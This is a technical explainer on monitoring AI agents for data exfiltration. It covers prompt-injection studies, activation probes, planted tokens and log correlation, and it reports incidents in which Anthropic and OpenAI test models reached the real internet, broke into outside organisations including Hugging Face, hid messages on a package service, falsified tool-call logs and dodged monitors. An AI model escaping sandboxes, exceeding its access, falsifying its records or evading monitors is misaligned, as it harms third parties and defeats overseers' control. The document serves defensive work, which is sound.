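A 30-byte API key is too small to stand out in an agent's traffic. But before a tricked agent can send the key, it has to read it, compose a request and call a tool. Model-level monitoring can check each of those steps. It can also show whose file an agent uploaded and which instruction led to the upload, details that a network alert lacks.

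### What each kind of monitor reads

In the refund example, a support agent reads a ticket containing an injected instruction and attaches another customer's file to a record that an outsider can open. Five kinds of monitor could check different parts of this sequence.

| Monitor | What it reads in this example | Main gap | Available to the illustrative organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The ticket, before the model reads it | New wordings of an instruction | Yes, at the model gateway |
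| Output filter | The answer to the support worker | Anything the agent does without mentioning it | Yes, at the gateway |
| Tool-call review | The tool's name and arguments, including the file and the customer number | What the tool does once it starts | Yes, at the gateway |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning before it acts | Reasoning that is incomplete or wrong | Only as far as the provider returns the reasoning |
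| Activation probe | The numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the text | Situations unlike those in the probe's training data | No, because the provider runs the model |

The answer to the support worker might say only that the refund has gone through, so an output filter would find nothing wrong. Tool-call review has the best chance of catching the problem because it can compare the file's owner with the customer on the record before the tool runs.

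None of the five would detect a tampered package that opens its own connection, as the LiteLLM malware did, because the model isn't involved. Network records, by contrast, show that 60,000 bytes went to the business application, regardless of what the model wrote about it, but not why they were sent.

### What a check on the answer misses

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how much an output filter can miss. They had an agent summarise a web page using Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The page contained a hidden instruction to send out a secret from the agent's context, the text available to the model. The researchers' server recorded whatever arrived.

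The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those 423 runs, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a filter that read only the answers could have caught about 21.

The researchers then compared defences, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A warning in the model's instructions | 67% | 67% |
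| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and marking together | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist's perfect score is unsurprising because the test domain was clearly not on the list. The more important result for monitoring is that the agent tried to send data in all 30 of those runs, and each attempt produced a refusal that could trigger an alert. The warnings made attempts less common, but when a warning failed, it produced no record. The allowlist check ran only when the agent's web tool executed a request, so it would have been easier to bypass than a separate proxy and firewall.

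The results for two content filters are harder to use. Neither filter let any data out either, but the agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active, but it isn't clear how the model could have known about the filter.

The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero, because the agent never contacted the researchers' server in 120 runs with harmless pages. But the agent had no information about the server in those runs. The result confirms that the hidden instructions caused the requests, and doesn't measure how often a network monitor would flag legitimate requests.

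When the agent split the secret over several requests, the first request contained sensitive data in 26% of runs, compared with 97% when it sent the secret whole. This is a good reason to examine all of a run's requests together. The paper reports 16% for the first three requests, which must be a mistake, because the first three include the first and the figure should therefore be at least 26%.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker by putting the secret directly in the context and giving the model minimal instructions. They tested only one model, but they expect that more capable models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably.

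### Probes, calibrated tokens and a running account of leakage

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tried to detect credential theft before, during and after the model writes its answer. They call the result a research prototype.

The first part is an activation probe. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the probe reads the activations in the last quarter of those layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. The position matters because the activations at each word reflect only the text up to that word. If a credential comes before an injected instruction, the activations at the credential can't show any effect of the instruction.

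For each layer, the probe calculates how far the activations are from those for 500 harmless prompts. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the formula is:

D = √Σ((zᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is one activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the harmless prompts, so D measures deviation from a baseline, as in traffic monitoring. A small neural network then combines the distances from all the layers into one score.

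On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. The false-positive rate was 1.5%. On a mixture of public benchmarks, the probe caught 88% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. The researchers knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they warn against expecting similar results in production. Even at a 1.5% false-positive rate, 100,000 harmless prompts a day would set off 1,500 false alarms.

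Ordinary text filters did worse on the same benchmarks. An input filter caught 60% of attacks and flagged 15% of harmless prompts, while an output filter caught 55% and flagged 8%.

The second part uses planted tokens. Chauhan and Revankar generate them from a statistical model of the characters in real credentials, so that a thief can't easily pick out the fakes. They add noise to the model to limit how much any one real credential influences it. To set the detector's threshold, they use its scores on harmless outputs instead of choosing a value by hand. If a thief picks one credential at random, the chance of detection is:

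P(detect) = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of planted tokens, m is the number of real credentials the model can read, and β is the detector's miss rate. With one real key, four planted ones and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detection is 79%. It could fall to zero if the context reveals which key works. On the public benchmarks, checking the output for planted tokens caught only 30% of attacks but raised no false alarms.

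The third part keeps a running total of leakage over a conversation, much as the cumulative sum does for daily uploads. After each answer, a trained model estimates how many bits of information about the secret the answer revealed. The system adds this estimate to the total and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits.

In 50 invented conversations that leaked a credential slowly, this method caught 90%, on average by the ninth of 20 turns. Three detectors that judged each turn separately caught between 0% and 12%. With so few conversations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The conversations it missed leaked their data early and ended before the total reached the limit. Starting a new conversation resets the total unless the organisation stores it for each user or agent.

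The running account can't replace a check for large leaks. The estimate adds at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, per turn, even if a single turn reveals the whole credential, so the total can't reach 10 bits before the third turn.

The most serious limit for agents is that the prototype doesn't examine tool-call arguments, which carried the data out in *Silent Egress*. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same checks to those arguments before the tool runs. In the illustrative organisation, the model gateway could do this for the planted tokens and the running account.

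### The internet connection that Anthropic didn't know about

For months in 2026, some of Anthropic's models took part in cybersecurity tests in which they were told they had no internet access but could in fact connect. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside partner, ran the test environment, which had internet access because of a misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

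After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

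Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review of a small sample would probably have missed them. The first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage was in effect a search for network activity in the models' own records. It looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts. Claude read those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

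Anthropic says it would have helped to check every access path beforehand, monitor the runs in real time and review network logs more thoroughly. A simpler measure, which it doesn't discuss, is an alert on any outbound connection other than those to the model's API. This would probably have revealed the open access the first time a model used it. The environment was supposed to have no internet connection, so the alert would have needed no baseline and no judgement about the model's intentions. It would have had to cover every machine in the exercise, because one of the models reached the internet through the machines it was attacking.

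How much an alert would have helped also depends on the run. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881 and published a malicious software package at around action 1,400. The run lasted at least ten hours, so if its actions were evenly spaced, there would have been more than seven hours to respond. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company's website at action 1,816 and was downloading its users' email addresses by action 1,841. If the visit to the website was that run's first outside connection, only an automatic block would have been fast enough.

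### When the model's reasoning misleads the monitor

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that the systems were part of a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic retracted this description and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a task.

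Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time by Anthropic, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. But during the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One offline monitor uses another Claude model to check transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness after the event. Another monitor, the tool-call classifier from Claude Code, can refuse an action before it runs.

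| Incident | Offline monitor | Tool-call classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions; about 50% with the reasoning removed | Would have denied 66% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have denied 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident, because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | Would have denied 7% |

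For Mythos 5, the offline monitor treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor might prevent this error, but it would have made detection worse for the internal research model, because the monitor flagged only that model's own account of the harm and none of its tool calls or their results. A better design is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and examine any run where the results differ sharply.

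Anthropic thinks the tool-call classifier let most of the research model's actions through because they looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic had left them off because they would also have stopped the tests themselves.

In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one of Anthropic's tools for reading the model's activations suggested that the model was representing the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. A record of connections to public addresses would have shown whether the environment was connected to the real internet, but not what the model believed.

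### What Anthropic changed in August and October

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity together.

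The organisation's own computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. That change came from a security programme that began in April and was mostly finished before July. Blocking this traffic couldn't have prevented the incidents, because they happened in a partner's environment.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases, this time from tests and internal work in which the models were allowed to use the web. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The police had already marked the tip as spam.

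An alert on any outbound connection would have been useless in this case, because visiting web pages was the model's job. A decrypting proxy could have recorded that the model submitted a form instead of just reading the page. But the model's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so a tool-call review that only enforced those instructions would have allowed the submission. A stricter rule requiring a person to approve anything an agent submits to an outside website would have caught it.

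Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring is reliable, and has dropped some public tests or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, citing TechCrunch, adds that the company plans to move its internal agents to central, isolated infrastructure and check them more often. The Tribune also reports that the new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the company already knew about those cases.

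### Joining the records

To compare what a model asked for with what left the network, the defender needs identifiers that appear in both sets of records. Three are enough: one for the run (a single task from start to finish), one for the agent and one for the tool call. The illustrative organisation could connect its records in four steps:

1. The agent's program creates a run identifier when a task begins and includes it, with the agent's name, in every request to the model gateway.
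2. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the gateway logs the call's identifier, the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The program that launches the tool passes the identifiers on to it. Monitoring software on the machine records which program opened each connection, and from which port.
4. The tool includes the identifiers when it asks the proxy for a connection. The proxy logs them with the host name and byte counts, then removes them so that they don't reach the outside service.

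Suppose agent 143 attaches a letter to customer 4417's record. The joined record might look like this:

| Source | Record |
|---|---|
| Model gateway | Run 58, agent 143, call 12, 14:02:07: attach `letter.pdf` to customer 4417 |
| Agent's machine | Run 58, call 12, 14:02:08: the customer-record tool opened a connection from port 50112 |
| Proxy | Run 58, agent 143, call 12, 14:02:08: `support.crm.example`, 60,000 bytes sent |

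If the letter is 58,000 bytes long, the upload is about the right size. If the proxy had recorded 600,000 bytes, the tool would have sent far more than the model's request specified.

Without identifiers, the defender would have to match records by agent and time. This would often work, because each agent opens a connection only about every 14 seconds on average. But if connections came at random, a two-second window would contain an unrelated one about 13% of the time. Agents also tend to open several connections at once, which makes matching harder.

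A compromised component on the agent's machine could copy a genuine identifier and attach it to its own connection. The launcher should therefore run where the agent can't change it, and each identifier should expire when the tool finishes. The record of which program opened the connection provides a second check.

One tool call can also lead to many connections. Installing a package may open dozens. If a tool instead keeps one connection open for several calls, a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic logs a single connection with one byte count. The organisation can turn off connection reuse for tools that handle customer records. It also has to protect the joined log, since the tool calls' arguments contain customer data.

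### What a disagreement means

Once the organisation has joined the records, it can look for cases where they don't match.

| Model-level record | Network record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call | A connection from the agent's machine | A tampered package; a tool server acting on its own; routine background software; a gap in the gateway's log |
| A tool call to an outside service | No connection | A stored result; a failed tool; a tool that the provider runs; a route that bypasses the sensors |
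| A small update | A much larger upload | A tool that sends more than the model asked for; repeated attempts after an error |
| An alert | The usual host and size | An injected instruction that uses a permitted service; a false alarm |
| No alert | An unusual size or destination | Misleading reasoning; a compromised tool; a new kind of task |
| Reasoning that calls the network closed or simulated | A connection to a public address | A misconfigured environment, as in Anthropic's tests |

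The first row is probably the most useful for finding tampered packages, because a connection without a matching tool call should be rare once the organisation has listed its background software. The second row is easy to overlook because nothing appears in the network log, but it may mean a route is missing from the inventory.

When the proxy's records and the model-level record conflict about what left, the defender should normally trust the proxy, because it runs on a separate machine that a compromised component can't easily alter. Only the model-level record shows the purpose of a transfer, and it may be wrong.

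Agreement doesn't prove that a transfer was legitimate either. In the refund example, the gateway's record and the proxy's would match.

### How often both monitors miss the same theft

Suppose a network monitor misses 40% of thefts and a model-level monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. But some thefts are hard for both, so the misses tend to be correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is:

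P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. For a correlation of 0.3:

0.08 + 0.3 × √(0.24 × 0.16) = 0.08 + 0.059 ≈ 14%

At worst, the combined miss rate is 20%. This happens when the network monitor misses every theft that the model-level monitor misses, so adding it doesn't raise the detection rate. The correlation between the two monitors' misses is then only about 0.61, rather than 1, because their miss rates differ.

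| Relationship between the misses | Thefts missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 8 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 14 |
| All of the better monitor's misses shared | 20 |

Chauhan and Revankar's benchmark results roughly indicate how strong the correlation might be. Their probe missed 12% of attacks, and the parts of their system that work without access to activations missed 29%. If these misses were independent, both would miss 3.5% of attacks, but the full system missed 6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.17.

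Another pair, the input filter and the planted tokens, missed fewer attacks together than they would have if their misses were independent. The filter missed 40% and the tokens missed 70%, so independent misses would give 28%, but the pair missed only 18%. The two must have tended to catch different attacks. These estimates are approximate because the researchers may have adjusted the thresholds when they combined the parts. Neither pair includes a network monitor.

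A defender can make errors less correlated by choosing monitors that rely on different evidence. Two monitors that read the model's reasoning could easily have made the same mistake about Mythos 5, but an alert on outbound connections wouldn't have, because it doesn't use the reasoning.

### Alerting on either signal or only on both

The joint miss rate applies if the organisation investigates whenever either monitor raises an alert. This catches the most thefts, but the organisation also has to deal with false alarms from both monitors. If it investigates only when both do, it gets far fewer false alarms but misses more thefts.

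Suppose again that 4 of the 400,000 daily connections carry stolen data, and that the organisation has matched every connection to a tool call. The network monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the model-level monitor 1%. The table is based on a correlation of 0.3 between the two monitors' misses and none between their false alarms.

| Alert when | Thefts caught per day, out of 4 | False alarms per day | Precision |
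|---|---|---|---|
| The network monitor flags | 2.4 | 400 | 0.6% |
| The model-level monitor flags | 3.2 | 4,000 | 0.08% |
| Either flags | 3.4 | 4,396 | 0.08% |
| Both flag | 2.2 | 4 | 35% |

At ten minutes per alert, an organisation would need about 92 full-time analysts to investigate every alert from either monitor. Investigating only the cases that both monitors flag would take about an hour a day, but would miss nearly half of the thefts.

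The last row is also optimistic because it assumes that the two monitors' false alarms are independent. They often have a common cause, such as a new kind of task that makes both the agent's traffic and its tool calls look unusual. With a correlation of 0.1, the monitors would raise false alarms together about 130 times a day instead of 4. Precision would drop from 35% to 1.6%, and the work would need nearly three analysts.

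The organisation can use different rules for different signals. A planted token on its way to an outside host, or a connection with no matching tool call, is rare enough in harmless traffic to justify an alert by itself. For weaker signals, such as a slightly large upload or a tool call that the reviewing model flags as unusual, it can require one from the network and one from monitoring of the model before raising an alert. It can also keep the weak signals that didn't lead to an alert and add them up for each run, in case a theft produces many of them.

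## Testing the monitoring and responding to alerts

The miss rates in these calculations were invented. To measure its own miss rates, the organisation has to stage harmless leaks and record which ones its monitors catch. A lack of IDS alerts is weak evidence that no data is leaking, because a sensor that has stopped working also raises no alerts. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a proposal to treat a failed control as seriously as a breach, and to send artificial events through each control so that staff discover silent failures.

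### Sending marked data along every route

The test team can work through the inventory of routes one row at a time:

1. Write down which control should block or flag the transfer, and how soon.
2. Put a random string, different for each test, into an invented customer record. This marker makes the record easy to find in any log.
3. Send the record from an agent's machine to a receiver that the organisation controls, such as an outside server, a second account at the code host, or a domain whose DNS server logs every query.
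4. Check whether the marker arrived. If it didn't, and no control logged a refusal, the test itself probably failed.
5. Record when the data left, when the first alert came, when a person opened it, and whether it identified the right agent.

For the illustrative organisation, the main tests might look like this:

| Route | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Contact the test server without using the proxy | The firewall refuses and raises an alert |
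| Proxy | Request a host that isn't on the allowlist | The proxy refuses and raises an alert |
| DNS | Look up a name that contains the marker | The resolver refuses, and the test domain's server receives nothing |
| Code host | Upload the record to the test team's own account | The proxy refuses the upload and raises an alert |
| Business application | Attach one invented customer's letter to another's record | Tool-call review raises an alert |
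| Model API | Include a planted token in a conversation | The gateway raises an alert |
| Package mirror | Request a package whose name contains the marker | No alert, but the name appears in the mirror's log |
| Hosted research assistant | Ask it to open a page on the test server | No alert, but the provider can supply a record of the request |

The last two tests check whether the organisation can get the outside operator's log when needed. Some providers restrict security testing, so the team should read their terms before testing.

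A slow leak takes longer to test because, at 5 MB a day, the cumulative sum would need about a month to raise an alert. The team can test the calculation the same day by adding the extra bytes to a copy of the proxy's log, but this doesn't test the log's collection.

The team should repeat the tests after every new tool, model version, allowlist entry or proxy update. It should also run them on a fixed schedule, because outside providers change their services without telling customers. OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. The tests also have to cover traffic that nobody thinks of as a transfer. Researchers found a DNS route out of ChatGPT's code sandbox, and OpenAI closed the route in February 2026. After the discovery, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised including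 DNS, telemetry (usage reports that software sends to its maker) and metadata channels in the threat model of any AI sandbox.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the team runs 30 tests and the monitors catch all 30. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of 30 catches in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest miss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

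p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Even if the monitors catch all 30 test thefts, they could still be missing nearly one theft in ten. A single miss in the 30 tests would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%.

| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row matters most for an organisation with ten routes. Splitting 30 tests evenly gives each route three, and three clean results are very little evidence about a route.

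The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A rule that looks for a fixed string will match the same record every time, so repeating one test 30 times provides hardly more evidence than running it once. The team should vary the size, encoding, time of day and machine. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of transfer the team tried. Catching readable customer records 30 times doesn't show whether the monitors would catch an encrypted file.

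The same calculation applies to delays. If the slowest of 30 alerts took 12 minutes, the team can be 95% confident that about 90% of such alerts arrive within 12 minutes.

### Responding in the right order

Suppose the proxy raises an alert because agent 143 has sent a planted token to an outside host. The staff on duty should take six steps:

1. Cut the connection at the proxy or the firewall, because the agent can't change either. They should disable the agent's proxy credential and also close its open connections, since some firewalls let an existing connection continue after a rule changes.
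2. Stop related runs. These include every agent that uses the same tool server, package version or credential, or that can exchange files with agent 143. Freezing a machine is better than deleting it, because deletion destroys evidence.
3. Preserve the logs by copying them to storage that the agents' machines can't alter. Outside providers may delete their own logs within weeks, so the request to keep them should go out the same day.
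4. Revoke every credential that the component could read, not only those in the captured traffic. If it could read a signing key, staff must replace that too, because anyone who holds the key can issue new credentials.
5. Identify the recipient. The proxy's log gives the host name, and a decrypted request may give the account. The service's operator can then lock the account and preserve its contents.
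6. Estimate the loss from the byte counts in the flow records.

If a real API key has leaked, one person should revoke it while another works through the first three steps. Cutting the connection doesn't help much, because the thief can use the key from anywhere.

The byte count gives a range for how much data left, but doesn't identify the files. If 60,000 bytes left, the component can't have sent a 1 GB database. But compressed text might be a quarter of its original size, so 2 GB of traffic could contain 8 GB of records. Monitoring software on the machine can narrow down which files were sent by showing which ones the component opened.

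SANS's *SEC536*, a page from a security training organisation, recommends rebuilding machines from known-good copies after an incident. Agents leave behind so much misleading material that a reconstruction of what they did may be wrong.

### What a delay costs

At 10 megabits per second, a transfer that continues for 30 minutes sends:

10 × 1,800 = 18,000 megabits = 2.25 GB

At about 10 megabits per second, an agent could send out a 1 GB customer database in about 13 minutes. If the firewall limited each agent to 1 megabit per second, an agent could send out at most 225 MB in half an hour, which would give staff time to respond.

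Stopping an agent by mistake does little harm in comparison. Each of the 200 agents makes about 250 connections an hour, so a 30-minute suspension delays about 125 connections. For strong signals, such as a planted token on its way to an outside host, the proxy should cut the connection automatically and let a person decide whether to restore it.

### The alerts at OpenAI in June and July 2026

An alert doesn't help if the person who reads it lets the run continue. The best-documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke in while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and could get software only through an internal package service. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

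The table follows OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep | Investigated, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the package service fails | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
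| 9 July | Outbound controls refuse a connection | OpenAI describes no response |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |

In a port sweep, a machine tries many ports or addresses to find out which ones respond. The responders on 27 June traced the sweep to the ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't have to stop. The test didn't allow agents to use the package service in these ways, which was a good reason to stop the run whatever its purpose. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but a port sweep may have looked normal in a hacking test, much as the Anthropic research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise to a classifier.

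The response on 5 July was much better. Responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and over the next day they removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. But OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response weren't aware of the message board or its significance, even though the responders on 27 June had already identified the board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt service.

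Testing the rebuilt service might not have prevented this, because the agents later used a flaw that was unknown at the time. But there had been a warning on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed.

On 9 July, another agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the permitted package service. As with Anthropic's tests, any outbound attempt from a supposedly offline sandbox deserved an investigation, and the intrusion was still more than a day away. The package service's own outbound traffic was also worth checking, because the first outside page the agents reached was a bug tracker, not a source of packages.

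Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from a single server, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 12 July, a 731 MB file came into OpenAI's environment through the package service. Software packages can be that large, so an alert based on volume alone could easily have missed it.

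The alert on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, concerned calls to the systems that manage identities and permissions. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the active runs at 17:37. If staff had paused the runs within an hour of the alert, the agents would not have read the secrets.

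OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone's report for Bloomberg, traces the company's knowledge back to late May. All three alerts in the table fell on a weekend, so it makes sense to run some of the marked-data tests on weekends, without telling the person on duty.

### How OpenAI discovered its own role

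Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

The response to the 19 July alert revealed the connection to Hugging Face. The agents had been storing files in someone else's account at an outside service, and OpenAI preserved those files before removing them. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also reported that the same outside account and the host name of OpenAI's package service had appeared in its investigation. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, it could have missed the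 credentials.

OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July but didn't make large cuts to the environment's network access until 20 July. It first denied all outbound access and later removed the package service. Cutting the network first would have been safer, because it would also have contained any run that the responders didn't know about. Finding every related run was difficult. OpenAI reported that the models from the affected family were shut down by 23 July, but it then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July.

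### Hugging Face's account

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring revealed the intrusion by correlating several signals. The monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's more detailed timeline from 27 July shows that several monitoring systems produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or put them together during the attack. This is compatible with the company's earlier account if the correlation worked but came late. In OpenAI's timeline, the first confidential data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face cut network access. Most of those hours fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed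 its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The investigation also shows why staff should revoke every credential that a component could read. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised the rest. Hugging Face found the others after working out how to decode them. Revoking only the secrets found in the first search would have left the other three-quarters in use.

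Hugging Face used flow logs to estimate the loss and ruled out a bulk copy of one internal database. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the only customer content accessed was five datasets connected with the tests. That conclusion covers only customer content, so it is consistent with OpenAI's statement about the four code repositories, which were Hugging Face's own.

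Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an openly downloadable model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside its environment. An organisation that plans to use AI to analyse attacks should choose and test a model before one happens.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

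OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Stopping only the agent behind an alert would have achieved almost nothing, because the related runs included every agent that could read the board.

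Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The difference matters for estimating a loss, because investigators who looked only for stolen solutions might not check everything the agents had read.

The review also shows why investigators can't fully trust logs from a compromised environment. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their tool calls, although the cases the reviewers found were small tests. Other transcripts had gaps. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it, so the reviewers couldn't rule out deletions, though they thought them unlikely. They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and noticed some of its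 mistakes only later.

The review doesn't assess how OpenAI handled its alerts. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, the company's planned remedies and the events of 19 July. OpenAI's own report is still the main source for the decisions on 27 June and 5 July.

### OpenAI's changes, and its claim about the new monitor

OpenAI is restricting its research machines to approved destinations, and high-risk work may use only a cached copy of the internet. Two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, are each meant to hold if the other fails. Connections to approved destinations now go through systems that detect intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. OpenAI is also adding decoys, automated tests of its controls, and a tool for stopping a whole class of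 test at once.

The new rules for staff address what went wrong on 27 June more directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its reasoning monitor flagging worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the run continued. The two periods still add up to an hour, long enough for 4.5 GB to leave at 10 megabits per second, and they begin only once the monitor has flagged something.

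OpenAI also claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

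This is the company's own judgement in hindsight. The people who built the monitor already knew what the agents had done, and the reported results don't include a false-positive rate. If it had also raised hundreds of false alarms that day, staff might have dismissed the true one. More seriously, an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had a real alert two weeks before the breach, and the staff who read it let the test continue.

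The DNS incident of 20 September was a fairer test, because nobody had prepared the monitor for that escape. The monitor caught it quickly and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but containment was still slow, and the run continued for more than two hours. The escape came almost a month after OpenAI announced its layered network controls, so the controls evidently didn't yet cover that route.

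The closest thing to an independent assessment is a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't establish how well the expanded version works. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public version is a short summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

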